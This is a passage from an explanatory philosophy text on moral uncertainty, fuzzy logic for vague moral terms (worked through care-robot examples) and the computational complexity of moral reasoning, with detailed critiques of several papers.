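This calculation needs a number from each theory, and many moral views don't provide any. Makins points out that the Ten Commandments don't specify how much worse it is to break one than another. Even when two theories provide numbers, their units may be unrelated. If you divide all of a theory's numbers by ten, it still ranks every act and gamble as before. But in the meat case this changes −20 to −2, and the meal's total rises from −1.1 to +0.7. If nothing determines which version is correct, the method doesn't produce a definite answer.

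Sometimes two moral theories overlap enough to measure value on a common scale. If you are sure that welfare matters but unsure whether beauty matters too, you can give a unit of welfare the same value in the theory that counts only welfare and the theory that counts both. This doesn't help you compare utilitarianism with Kant's ethics.

Ted Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst available acts as equally large on every theory. In the meat case, each theory would give its preferred meal 1 and the other 0, so meat would score 0.9 and the vegetarian meal 0.1. With only two options, this always favours the one more likely to be right, so it removes the sensitivity to stakes that was the point of the method. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord instead give every theory the same variance across all possible options, where variance measures how widely a theory's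 values are spread. This allows the stakes to differ from one choice to another. But there are infinitely many possible options, and the variance depends on how they are weighted, a choice that seems arbitrary.

Makins would replace the question "How much value does this theory give the act?" with "How much would I want to do it if the theory were true?" Your desires then put every theory on a single scale, even the Ten Commandments. The drawback is that the advice depends on how much you care about morality, so it could permit someone who would hardly mind doing a grave wrong to eat the meat. Makins explicitly offers this as an account of rational choice, in which people balance morality against their other aims. It is more plausible as that than as an account of what they morally ought to do.

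### Tiny credences and endless doubt

Suppose you have a one-in-a-million credence in a theory on which eating the meal is worth −10 million, and are otherwise sure that it is worth +1. The expected value of eating it is about −9, so the method rules out the meal because of a theory you think is almost certainly false. Makins calls this "swamping", and notes that it comes from the same sensitivity to stakes that made the method attractive.

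You could ignore very small credences, but any cut-off seems arbitrary, and small risks add up over many choices. You could also limit how much value any theory can assign, though this runs into the problem shown in the skiers example.

Some also argue that small chances of enormous benefits should sometimes decide what we do. Suppose you can either give a benefit worth 1 to one person chosen at random from a million, or take a one-in-a-million chance of giving all million people a benefit worth 1.1. Each person is equally likely to benefit either way but would gain more from the second option if they did, so it looks better for each of them. Yet choosing it means giving up a certain benefit to one person and almost certainly helping no one. Rejecting every such gamble therefore also has a drawback, because it means turning down options that look better for each person. This doesn't make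 it sensible to base your choices on just any wild theory, though.

You may also doubt the method. You might have a credence of 0.6 in maximising expected choiceworthiness and 0.4 in following your favourite theory. You then need a rule for combining these two methods, and you might doubt that rule as well. Weatherson thinks this regress defeats the whole project. Andrew Sepielli replies that it can be better to take more of your doubts into account even if you can never include them all. Philip Trammell has proved that, under fairly strong assumptions, the higher-order methods eventually agree on how to rank the options, so you could be sure what to do while remaining unsure which method was right. These replies make the regress less threatening, but a particular person's doubts may not satisfy Trammell's assumptions.

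### Voting, bargaining and sharing

If moral theories only rank acts, you can treat them like voters, giving each one votes in proportion to your credence in it. This avoids comparing units between theories, but the result depends on the voting system. In Lloyd's case, A wins if you count only each theory's first choice, but B wins if you count the top two, because it is in the top two of both theories. Rankings also don't show whether an act is slightly wrong or an atrocity.

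Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt explored an approach that treats moral theories as parties to a negotiation and gives more bargaining power to the more credible ones. Lloyd considers a donor who has 60 per cent credence that global health charities are the best use of her money, and 40 per cent credence that charities for future generations are. Suppose that, according to each theory, a dollar does five times as much good in the cause it favours as in the other. To maximise expected choiceworthiness, the donor would give everything to global health, but many people find it natural to split the money 60/40.

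The usual bargaining formula takes each theory's gain over what it would get without an agreement, raises it to the power of your credence in the theory, and maximises the product. Let *h* be the percentage given to global health, and suppose that without an agreement each theory would get its worst outcome. If value is proportional to money, you maximise:

*h*^0.6 × (100 − *h*)^0.4

The answer is *h* = 60. But if the health theory is averse to risk, so that value rises only with the square root of the money, its share falls to about 43 per cent. Lloyd considers this a defect, since your credence in the theory hasn't changed. It is also unclear what would happen without an agreement, because the theories aren't really negotiating. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer expected choiceworthiness.

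Lloyd's alternative gives moral theories something like property rights over a person's resources, in proportion to her credence in each theory. This supports the 60/40 split even when one theory is risk-averse. Lloyd acknowledges that proportional splitting can be a bias. Investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their money into bonds, and do the reverse when offered four stock funds and one bond fund. Even after reflection, Lloyd finds the proportional answer more convincing for moral doubt. The approach is most natural for money, which can be divided. Lloyd extends it to choices between separate options, but the pond case involves only one decision, and the child's rescue cannot be divided.

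### What is a moral credence about?

Moral credences are hard to measure because nobody could settle a bet on, for example, whether a promise made under painkillers is binding. An old message might settle a bet on whether you ever promised to help Petunia. Still, if moral claims are true or false, we can at least say what moral credences are about.

Non-cognitivists think that moral judgements express attitudes, such as disapproval, and aren't true or false. This causes a problem for expected choiceworthiness, which multiplies how sure you are that an act is wrong by how wrong it would be. Suppose one person is certain that eating meat is a minor wrong, worth −2, and another has a credence of 0.1 that it is a grave wrong, worth −20. Both judgements contribute −2 to the total, but the second person is in doubt and the first isn't. If a moral judgement is just disapproval of a certain strength,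 it is hard to see how to represent this difference.

A non-cognitivist could say that the second person is unsure whether she would disapprove of eating meat if she knew all the facts and thought clearly. Whether she would disapprove is a question about her psychology with a true or false answer, so she can have a credence about it. But she might also worry that she would still be wrong even then, and this credence doesn't capture that worry. Alternatively, the 0.1 could measure how much influence an attitude has on her decisions. It would then be a weight rather than a probability, and we would need some other reason to think that such weights must add up to 1, or change with new evidence as probabilities should.

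## Can fuzzy logic represent vague moral terms?

A credence of 0.5 that an act is wrong makes sense if the act either is wrong or isn't, and you can't tell which. But sometimes there seems to be nothing left to find out. Wen notes that many people think it permissible to kill one person to save a billion but not to save five. For some number in between, it seems vague whether the killing is permissible, even if you know exactly how many people it would save. In *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, Dougherty describes a human developing from a few cells to a child in an artificial incubator. At some point we give it a higher moral status than a cat, but it is hard to believe that it gains this status in a particular millisecond.

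Vague terms lead to the sorites paradox. If killing one person to save a billion is permissible, and saving one person fewer never makes it impermissible, then repeating that step enough times implies that killing one person to save five is permissible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic*, fuzzy logicians answer that each step is almost but not completely true, and that the small losses of truth add up.

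### Degrees and operators

Lotfi Zadeh introduced fuzzy sets in 1965. An ordinary set either contains a thing or doesn't, but a fuzzy set contains it to some degree from 0 to 1. If a remark belongs to the set of cruel remarks to degree 0.7, fuzzy logic treats "the remark was cruel" as true to degree 0.7. Membership degrees aren't probabilities.

The standard operators are:

- **"A and B"** has the smaller of the two degrees.
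- **"A or B"** has the larger of the two degrees.
- **"Not A"** has 1 minus the degree of A.

In fuzzy logic, if a remark is cruel to degree 0.7 and deceitful to degree 0.4, it is "cruel and deceitful" to degree 0.4, "cruel or deceitful" to degree 0.7, and "not cruel" to degree 0.3. The degrees of the parts always determine the degree of the whole. Probabilities don't work this way. If rain and wind each have a probability of 0.5, the probability of both can be anything from 0 to 0.5, depending on how they are correlated.

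Fuzzy logicians also use other versions of "and". One multiplies the degrees, which gives 0.28 for "cruel and deceitful". Another, named after the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, adds them and subtracts 1, with a minimum of 0, which gives 0.1. All three versions agree with ordinary logic when every degree is 0 or 1.

One way to understand the difference is to treat degrees as votes. Suppose 70 people out of 100 call the remark cruel and 40 call it deceitful. If people differ only in how sceptical they are, everyone who accepts "deceitful" also accepts "cruel", so 40 accept both. This matches the standard "and", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a voting interpretation that justifies it in roughly this way. If the two groups overlap as little as possible, only 10 people accept both, which matches Łukasiewicz's version. If the two opinions are unrelated, about 28 accept both,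 which matches multiplication.

*Survey of Various Fuzzy and Uncertain Decision-Making Methods* (2026) describes a general scheme for fuzzy ethical decisions. The scheme scores each action from 0 to 1 on dimensions such as privacy and fairness, then combines the scores with if-then rules. The designer chooses which fuzzy "and" operator the rules use.

### A robot that opens curtains

Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, apply fuzzy logic to a care robot. The robot should open the curtains when the user asks, unless she is undressed, unless she is highly distressed. They rewrite this defeasible rule as three instructions:

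1. If the user is dressed, open the curtains.
2. If she is undressed but not highly distressed, leave them closed.
3. If she is undressed and highly distressed, open them.

The order of these instructions already ranks severe distress above privacy. Fuzzy logic only helps the robot decide whether "dressed" and "highly distressed" apply.

In the example, the user scores a dress at 1, nightwear at 0.8, trousers or a skirt at 0.5, a top at 0.4, socks or a hat at 0.1, and jewellery or sunglasses at 0. She counts as dressed at 0.8 or above. Assadi and Inverardi call these scores "possibilities", but the scores work as membership degrees. In winter she may be more likely to wear socks than a sundress, but the sundress makes her fully dressed and the socks hardly count towards being dressed.

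Their formula takes the highest score for each kind of garment and sums these scores, so a second pair of socks adds nothing. A top and trousers score 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, so the user counts as dressed.

The algorithm printed in the paper gives a different answer. It runs one round for each garment, and each round looks at the highest score on the list. If that score is at least 0.8, the user is dressed. If the score is lower and new, the algorithm adds it to a total and checks whether the total exceeds 0.8. If the algorithm has already counted that score, it deletes it from the list. For a top and trousers this produces:

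| Round | Highest score on the list | What happens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 (trousers) | The algorithm adds it | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 (trousers, still on the list) | The algorithm deletes it | 0.5 |

The algorithm classifies a user in a T-shirt and trousers as undressed, because two garments allow only two rounds and it never reaches the T-shirt. If she puts on sunglasses, which score 0, the algorithm runs a third round. It then adds 0.4 for the T-shirt, which brings the total to 0.9, and classifies her as dressed.

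Deleting each score once it has been added would fix this, but not a second fault. Suppose another user scores both tops and trousers at 0.5. The algorithm counts each score only once, so it ignores the second garment as a duplicate and gives a total of 0.5, while the formula gives 1. These are programming mistakes rather than objections to fuzzy logic, but a trial with a few clothed people would probably have exposed them. Assadi and Inverardi illustrate the method with this one scenario and report no trial with users.

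The robot estimates distress from age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. Each reading belongs, to some degree, to categories such as Low, Medium and High. For a 40-year-old, a heart rate between 90 and 153 is fully Medium and one above 180 is fully High. A rate of 162 is a third of the way from 153 to 180, so it is Medium to degree 2/3 and High to degree 1/3.

Rules then connect the readings to distress. For example, if the user is old and her blood pressure, heart rate and temperature are all High, her distress is High. Four signs with three levels each have 81 combinations, and someone has to decide what each of them means. A rule is only as strong as its weakest match, because "and" takes the minimum. Low, Medium and High distress count as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the robot takes an average in which stronger rules count for more:

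distress = sum of (rule strength × distress level) ÷ sum of rule strengths

A distress score above 0.6 counts as highly distressed. In Assadi and Inverardi's example, the user scores 0.635, so the robot opens the curtains although the user is undressed. They don't show the arithmetic, but a simplified case with heart rate as the only sign shows how the formula works. At 162 beats per minute, distress is (2/3 × 0.5) + (1/3 × 0.8) = 0.6, so the curtains stay closed. At 163, it is about 0.61, so the robot opens them.

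### Scoring risk and wisdom

Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, consider a care robot whose patient, a competent adult, refuses her medicine. The robot can accept the refusal, try again later or try again now. It rates the severity of the patient's illness and her mental condition from 0 to 10, and fuzzy rules turn these ratings into a low, medium or high risk of physical harm. The robot accepts the refusal if the risk is low and tries again immediately if it is high.

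Dyoub and Lisi check the rules with a fuzzy Petri net, a diagram with circles for statements, bars for rules, and arrows that show which statements lead to which. Each statement has a degree of truth and each rule has a degree of certainty. Following the arrows shows whether any rules are missing, redundant, contradictory or circular, and the twelve rules in the example had none of these faults. However, comparing the model with a reference version discussed with experts showed that it omitted the long-term consequences of missing the medicine, so Dyoub and Lisi added them.

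They then ran two numerical checks, each requiring a result above 0.7. In the first, the illness is severe to degree 0.9 and the patient's mental condition is bad to degree 0.8. The rule connecting these to high risk has a certainty of 0.9, so the result is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which passes. In the second, a medium illness and a good mental condition imply low risk, and low risk with medium long-term consequences implies "try again later". The result is 0.64, which fails.

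The second result should be lower still under Dyoub and Lisi's formula, because they left out the certainty of the last rule. Including it gives 0.64 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Both rules in the chain have a certainty of 0.8, so the result could never exceed 0.64, even if every input were completely true. The failure therefore reflects the certainties attached to the rules, not whether trying again later is the right thing to do.

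No patients took part, and Dyoub and Lisi had programmed only the part that calculates risk. The example also has no separate score for the patient's right to refuse, which is morally important, because the only risk it considers is physical harm. If that risk is high, the robot asks again immediately, however firmly the patient has refused.

Kaman, Sharma and Banerjee (2025), in *Modeling Wise Decision Making*, tested their model on people. They used Z-numbers, another of Zadeh's inventions, which pair a fuzzy value with a measure of confidence. They showed 13 stick-figure dilemmas, including one about a drowning child, to 100 people in India aged 10 to 39. The participants said aloud what they would do and why, then rated how wise their decision was.

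In each participant's answer, a program counted phrases associated with five components of wisdom, such as "if I were in that situation" for perspective-taking and "I might be wrong" for humility. It divided the counts by the answer's length, and 21 fuzzy rules turned the results into a wisdom score. The confidence half of the Z-number came from the participant's own rating, so that half measures how sure participants were of themselves rather than how reliable the score is.

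The model rated 90 people Low, 10 Moderate and nobody High. Its scores correlated at only about 0.2 with two established wisdom questionnaires. They correlated more strongly, at −0.31, with extraversion, which Kaman and colleagues had included as a trait that should be unrelated to wisdom. Kaman and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and suggest that older participants might score higher.

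The rules may be a bigger problem. One assigns Low wisdom to anyone who scores low on both perspective-taking and humility. A person who answered every dilemma as briefly as "I'd save the child" would be rated Low, although that is an excellent answer to the pond dilemma. The model seems to measure how people talk about their decisions more than how good the decisions are.

### Exact numbers for inexact words

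Fuzzy logic can describe a remark as cruel to degree 0.7, but it is hard to see what could make the degree 0.7 rather than 0.71. Constantinescu, in *Moral Vagueness*, finds it comic that the Pythagoreans are said to have assigned the number 4 to justice, and exact degrees of cruelty invite a similar reaction. Degrees are meant to avoid a sharp line between cruel and not cruel, but they introduce a sharp line around every degree of cruelty. When someone has to act, a cut-off also brings back the original line, just as one extra heartbeat per minute can determine whether the curtains are opened.

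In the robot's case, we can treat the exact cut-off as an artefact of the model, like the pond that goes from full to empty in a week. The user chooses the scores for her own clothes, so they need only suit her. But this doesn't work for "cruel" or "wrong", because one person can't decide what those words apply to.

Another reply is that only the order of the degrees matters. In one fuzzy logic, named after Kurt Gödel and Michael Dummett, whether a formula is completely true depends only on which degrees are higher than which, so changing 0.7 to 0.71 makes no difference if the order stays the same. But the robot adds scores and compares them with a threshold, so it needs the actual numbers. The degrees may not even have a complete order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) points out that we may be unable to say which of two reddish patches is redder if they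 differ in both hue and brightness. Likewise, a brief, savage humiliation may be neither more nor less cruel than a mild one that lasts for years, nor exactly as cruel.

The philosopher Nicholas Smith gives a better reply, that no single assignment of degrees is correct. Williams, in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, describes the result as a "cloud" of acceptable interpretations that put the boundaries in different places. Suppose any score from 0.4 to 0.6 is acceptable for a top, and trousers score 0.5. The total is between 0.9 and 1.1, so the user is dressed on every acceptable scoring. If trousers may score as little as 0.3, the total can fall to 0.7, and the robot should ask her. Allowing a range makes the numbers much less arbitrary, although someone can still ask why it stops at 0.3 rather than 0.29.

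### "Wrong and not wrong"

A more serious objection is that fuzzy logic can give implausible results when it combines related borderline claims. Suppose "the act is wrong" is true to degree 0.5. Then "the act is not wrong" is also true to degree 0.5, and the standard rule for "and" makes "the act is wrong and not wrong" half true. Most people would call that a contradiction and therefore completely false.

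The same problem arises without an explicit contradiction. Suppose that killing one person to save 1,000 is permissible to degree 0.5, and that killing one to save 1,001 is permissible to the same or nearly the same degree. The claim "it is permissible to save 1,000 this way but not 1,001" is then about half true. But if the only difference is that one more person survives, the claim should be completely false, wherever the threshold for permissibility lies.

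If "the act is wrong" is true to degree 0.5, Łukasiewicz's "and" makes "the act is wrong and the act is not wrong" completely false, as a contradiction should be, because 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. But it also makes "the act is wrong and the act is wrong" completely false, when this should be exactly as true as "the act is wrong". Any version of "and" that uses only the degrees of the parts must give both sentences the same result, because the parts have degrees of 0.5 and 0.5 in each.

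A fuzzy logician can accept that some contradictions are half true, and point out that people do say "it was wrong and it wasn't" about borderline cases. This reply is more plausible for that sentence than for the one about 1,000 and 1,001 lives. Dorothy Edgington instead keeps degrees of truth but rejects the principle that the degrees of a sentence's parts determine the degree of the whole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this preserves classical logic, and later philosophers have suggested that her degrees have the structure of probabilities. Her approach solves the problem by giving up the feature that distinguished fuzzy logic from probability.

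### When the minimum is the wrong "and"

The standard "and" also ignores how reasons add up. Suppose one plan scores 0.4 for privacy, 0.4 for fairness and 0.4 for openness, while another scores 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9. The minimum is 0.4 for both, so the second plan's higher scores make no difference. The standard "or" has a similar fault. Suppose seeing each of Max's two aunts is worth 0.4 and the inconvenience of the wedding counts for 0.6. Taking the maximum gives seeing both aunts a value of only 0.4, which is less than 0.6, so Max stays at home.

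Multiplying the scores would favour the second plan, but it penalises plans that are scored on more dimensions. A plan that scores 0.9 on each of ten dimensions gets about 0.35, which is less than a plan that scores 0.4 on a single dimension.

Fuzzy logicians can reply that "and" was never meant to weigh reasons. The minimum works well for conditions that are all necessary. Consent, for example, has to be informed and free, and giving more information to someone under threat doesn't make her consent any better. For reasons that compensate for each other, a designer can use a sum or an average, as Assadi and Inverardi do for garments. This is a good reply, but fuzzy logic only supplies a scale. Someone still has to decide which considerations are necessary conditions, which can be traded off, and how much each counts.

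### A line nobody can find

Epistemicists think vague terms have sharp boundaries that we can't discover. On this view, killing one person to save others becomes permissible at an exact number of lives saved, and one step in the sorites argument is false. In *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, Hawthorne (2022) defends this account of moral terms against several recent objections.

Epistemicism handles logically connected claims easily. An act is either wrong or not, so "wrong and not wrong" is always false. If you don't know where the line falls, you can assign credences to its possible locations, and your credence that it falls between 1,000 and 1,001 lives will be tiny rather than 0.5.

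It is hard to believe that such a line exists. Timothy Williamson, a leading epistemicist, says that speakers' use of a word fixes its boundary in a way too complicated for us to work out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy comments that this seems to multiply mysteries. Someone who believes in objective moral facts could say that those facts fix the line instead. But Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, argues that if such facts exist, moral vagueness is in the world itself, not just in our words or knowledge.

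The dispute affects what people should do. *Ethical Vagueness and Practical Reasoning* (2017) argues that in vague cases we ought to maximise expected moral value, but that what this recommends depends on which theory of vagueness is true. Suppose you follow a rule against any act with more than a 5 per cent chance of being murder, and killing one person to save 1,000 is a borderline case of murder. If a hidden line separates murder from other killings, and your credence that this killing is murder is 0.5, your rule forbids it. If the killing is instead murder to degree 0.5, no chance is involved, and you would need a different rule.

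## Is moral reasoning too hard to compute?

The utilitarian principle can be stated in one sentence, but nobody at the pond has time to work out what it requires. Computer scientists measure this kind of difficulty by how quickly the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size.

### Tractable, intractable and undecidable problems

Suppose a river is about to flood, and an official can choose from 30 measures, such as opening a shelter, closing a bridge or sending boats. If the measures don't affect each other, the official can judge each one separately, which takes 30 judgements. But closing the bridge might cut off the shelter. If any measure can interact with any others, the official may have to judge every combination. Thirty measures have about 1.07 billion combinations, and judging one per second would take the official 34 years. With 60 measures, a computer that judged a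 billion combinations per second would need about 37 years, and with 70, more than 37,000 years.

A problem is tractable if some method solves every case in time that grows moderately with the size of the case, for example in proportion to the size or its square. It is intractable if every method that always gives the right answer takes time that grows much faster in the worst cases. Faster computers don't help much in the flood example, because each extra measure doubles the work. A problem is undecidable if no method gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs.

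The results below often use two technical terms, NP-hard and PSPACE-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, even if finding one is slow, as with a large sudoku. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP, so a fast method for one would provide a fast method for every problem in NP. Computer scientists generally assume that no such method exists, and the results below depend on this assumption. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and they are at least as hard as anything in NP.

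### Which moral theory is hardest to follow?

Reynolds's *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations* (2005) was an early comparison of hedonism, consequentialism and deontology. For each position, Reynolds defined a condition that an act must satisfy and analysed how long the condition takes to check. Hedonism was the easiest, and the other two were equally hard. According to Stenseke and Balkenius's *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, Reynolds found that both take exponential time in the worst case, as the flood problem does.

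Lindner, Mattmueller and Nebel (2019) studied moral judgements about whole plans instead of single acts. Their result differed from Reynolds's earlier one, according to Stenseke and Balkenius. Checking a plan against two forms of deontology takes time proportional to the plan's length, but checking it against utilitarianism is PSPACE-complete.

This difference makes sense for plans, because you can check a plan for forbidden acts by reading through it once, but you may have to search through all the other plans to find out whether any would have done more good. The deontological check is quick, though, only because someone has already decided which acts to forbid. Comparing the difficulty of moral theories therefore means little until we specify the task and what the person doing it already knows.

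### Three hard problems

Consequentialists need to predict what an act will cause. One standard tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram that links causes to effects and gives the probability of each effect for every combination of its direct causes. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that using one to calculate the probability of an outcome, such as a dam failing, is NP-hard. If each event depends only on the one before it, as when rain fills the river and the river strains the dam, you can work along the chain one link at a time. But when many events share causes, the number of combinations can become enormous. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximating the probability to a guaranteed accuracy is NP-hard in general.

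Some deontologists justify moral rules by asking which ones everybody could accept. If people accept rules out of self-interest, we can look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody would gain by changing strategy alone. Every game with finitely many players and options has at least one, but it may be bad for everyone. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has an equilibrium that gives each player at least a specified benefit. The problem is hard because each person's best strategy depends on what everyone else does, so we can't settle the strategies one at a time. A shared signal, such as a traffic light, makes this easier because people who follow it don't have to predict one another. A computer can quickly find some stable arrangement of this kind, though finding the best one can still be hard.

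Virtue ethicists emphasise learning from experience. Suppose a learner sees acts labelled "courageous" or "not courageous", each scored on features such as danger and the importance of the goal. The learner looks for a weight for each feature and a cut-off that together reproduce the labels. If some set of weights fits every label, a computer can find it quickly. If none does, perhaps because the teacher mislabelled a few acts, the learner doesn't know which labels to ignore, so finding the weights that make the fewest errors is NP-hard.

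These results don't refute the theories, because a consequentialist can hold that the best act is right even if nobody can identify it. Hare's distinction between archangels and proletarians allows for this. The results are a bigger problem for models of how people reason, since someone who decides within a second or two is almost certainly not searching through every combination of acts.

### Why hard problems can have good enough answers

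A proof that a problem is NP-hard concerns the worst cases as the problem grows, so small cases can still be easy. For example, five flood measures have only 32 combinations, including doing nothing. Many larger cases also have a structure that makes them easier, like the chain from the rain to the dam.

We can also settle for less than the best answer. Suppose a rescue boat can carry 100 kg of medical packages, and each package weighs no more than that and helps a known number of people. Finding the load that helps the most people is NP-hard, but there is a quick alternative:

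1. Load the packages in order of people helped per kilogram, and stop at the first one that doesn't fit.
2. Compare this load with the package that didn't fit, and take whichever helps more people.

This always helps at least half as many people as the best possible load. If you could add just enough of the last package to fill the boat, no other load would help more people. So the packages already loaded and the whole of the last one together help at least as many people as the best load. Whichever of the two helps more people must therefore help at least half as many as the best load.

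The guarantee may not be good enough morally. Suppose one package weighs 51 kg and helps 52 people, while two others weigh 50 kg and help 50 people each. The quick method loads the first package, which leaves no room for either of the others, and helps 52 people. The best load is the other two packages, which would help 100. Whether the time saved justifies the loss depends on how urgent the situation is. For some problems, including calculating probabilities in an unrestricted Bayesian network, no fast method has a useful guarantee. Dagum and Luby later found one for networks that exclude probabilities very close to 0, but the user may want to predict a rare disaster.

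Stenseke and Balkenius tested another way to reduce computation. They simulated ten situations, each with several possible acts whose values ranged from −40 to +40. The programs started without these values. One program tried every act and then compared all the results each time the situation recurred. A second accepted any act with a positive result, which was faster but often missed the best act. A third made the full comparison once, stored the best act as a rule, and followed it from then on. It got the same final results as the first program with a twentieth of the computation.

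The third program did well because the same ten situations kept recurring and a bad first attempt caused no lasting harm. People can't learn how to respond to a real drowning child this way, because the child could die on the first attempt. Still, the experiment shows how a simple moral rule can preserve the result of a long calculation.

### Does the halting problem rule out moral machines?

In *Why Machines Can’t Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) argues that a machine that has learned its moral principles from data cannot be a moral agent, whatever those principles are. The argument relies on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

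The halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop, is undecidable. If a checking program could always solve it, we could write a second program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. This program would stop if the checker predicted that it would run forever, and otherwise run forever. The checker would be wrong either way, so no perfect checker can exist.

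Passamonti imagines a military drone on its way to bomb enemy aircraft when civilians gather beside the target. The drone has to reconsider the strike in light of three commitments: to destroy military targets, to minimise collateral damage and to respect international law. If it keeps calculating for ever, it will carry out the strike without having decided to. The argument is roughly:

1. A moral agent must reach a decision in every situation, and in time to act on it.
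2. Because of the halting problem, no "Moral Checking Machine" can guarantee that the drone's program will always do this.
3. So the drone isn't a moral agent.

The halting problem sets a limit on moral reasoning. Suppose a bomb in a town will explode if a certain program ever stops, and evacuating the town is the best choice only if the bomb will explode. A method that found the best choice for every possible program would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no single procedure can decide every imaginable moral case. Officials could still act sensibly on probabilities, as Jill did when she prescribed the safe drug.

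Undecidability applies to infinite families of questions, so proving that a family of moral questions is undecidable doesn't show that any particular question in it is. If "Should the drone strike this base now?" has a right answer, either a program that only prints "yes" or one that only prints "no" will give it, though we may not know which. For any finite number of cases with right answers, a program could look up the answers in a table.

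Despite the halting problem, we can prove that some programs will stop. This is easy for a program that only reads through a list once. Passamonti accepts that the drone may be able to compute many of its decisions, but argues that its learned principles are too inscrutable for anyone to tell in advance which ones. Even without understanding them, an engineer could add a separate timer that aborts the strike if the drone hasn't reached a decision within two seconds. Passamonti might reply that running out of time isn't a moral decision, but that would be an objection to how the drone decides, and the halting problem is irrelevant to that.

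Passamonti also claims that a human operator "would always decide on a new action", but gives no argument for this. People sometimes freeze in emergencies, and when they do decide in time, they often do so because they stop deliberating, which a machine can do too. If moral agency requires a guarantee that one will always decide, people may not be moral agents either. To show that Turing's limit doesn't apply to humans, Passamonti would need evidence that human thought can solve problems that no program can.

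Planning can also be undecidable. Omid Madani and colleagues proved in 2003 that no procedure always finds the best plan for someone who can observe only part of the situation and cares about an infinite future. But it can still be possible to find a nearly best plan. If each step counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, everything after the first hundred steps has less than 0.003 per cent of the total weight. As long as the stakes at each step are limited, a planner can ignore those later steps and lose very little. Planning even a hundred steps may still take far too long.

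### Breadth and depth

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, ask how someone with limited computing resources should divide them between considering more people and looking further ahead. They represent a moral situation as a network of people or groups, with a link wherever one's condition affects another's. Breadth, *b*, is the number of people or groups represented plus the number of links. Depth, *H*, is the number of steps over which the planner traces the consequences. The cost is:

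cost = α*b* + β*bH*^*p*

Here α is the cost of representing each item, β is the cost of tracing its changes, and *p*, which is at least 1, determines how fast the cost rises with depth. With a budget *B*, the greatest affordable depth is:

*H* = (*B*/(β*b*) − α/β)^(1/*p*)

Suppose α, β and *p* are all 1 and the budget is 1,000. Increasing the number of items a planner represents from 10 to 100 reduces how far ahead the planner can look from 99 steps to 9. Breadth can also grow faster than the number of people. If everyone affects everyone else, going from five people to ten raises the number of links from 10 to 45 and the breadth from 15 to 55.

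Kanwal and colleagues illustrate the effects of limited depth and breadth with a social network of two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who links the two groups. Each user has a polarisation score, which starts at 1 for the extremists, 0.6 for the connector and 0 for the moderates. A sanction immediately sets a user's score to 0.2 and cuts their influence to a tenth. It also causes resentment, which pushes the score back up and fades by 5 per cent per step. The value of each step is lower when users are more polarised and, to a lesser extent, when linked users disagree. Later steps count for less, at the same 90 per cent rate as before. The totals are negative, so those closer to zero are better:

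| Depth | Sanction the extremists only | Sanction the connector as well |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| Unlimited | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A planner with a depth of 2 chooses the wider sanction, which is worse in the long run. Kanwal and colleagues call the resulting loss, about 0.32, "regret". The figures for depth 2 cover only the starting moment and the one after it, although the printed formula includes a third. Adding the third gives −0.372 for the narrower sanction and −0.177 for the wider one, so the planner would still choose the wider one. According to the model's equations, the narrower sanction first scores higher when the planner counts seven moments.

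Kanwal and colleagues attribute the reversal to the connector's resentment gradually spreading through the whole network. Judging from the equations, this is only part of the explanation. After nine steps, the extremists' scores are about 0.53 under the wider sanction and 0.26 under the narrower one, while the moderates' are about 0.05 and 0.10. At that point, the wider sanction is still protecting the moderates, and most of the damage is among the extremists. When the platform sanctions only the extremists, the connector becomes the main influence on them and pulls them towards the moderates. Sanctioning the connector as well weakens that influence.

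Limited breadth can cause the same loss. If the planner puts the extremists and the connector into a single group, it has to treat all three alike and can't choose the narrower sanction at any depth. Grouping only the two extremists also saves effort but keeps the better option available, so the result depends on which distinctions the planner keeps as well as how many.

### How far the trade-off depends on the model

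The social network example shows that limited depth and limited breadth can each lead to a bad choice, but not that anyone has to sacrifice one for the other, since five users are few enough to represent in full. The trade-off comes from the cost formula, and other reasonable formulas give different results. Kanwal and colleagues acknowledge that planning may require comparing exponentially many sequences of acts, but leave this out of the formula. If there are two options at each step and the planner must trace every sequence, the budget of 1,000 allows a depth of 4 with 10 items and 2 with 100. Ten times the breadth then reduces depth by only two steps, instead of the ninety under the original formula.

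In other cases, looking further ahead may take very little extra computation. The equations for the social network are simple enough to solve with algebra for the entire future, without tracing any steps. Also, when a planner groups people together, Kanwal and colleagues count only the groups toward the planner's computation, but calculate the consequences from the full network. A planner who knew only about the groups would make forecasting errors that the model leaves out.

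The framework also assumes that the planner knows how to measure welfare and how each act will affect everyone. In the example, the planner knows exactly how much resentment a sanction causes and how fast it fades. If sanctions caused no resentment, the wider one would be better at every depth. A real moderator would have to estimate these effects and might overlook some. The moderator would also have to decide how bad disagreement is compared with polarisation, which is a moral question that computing power can't settle.

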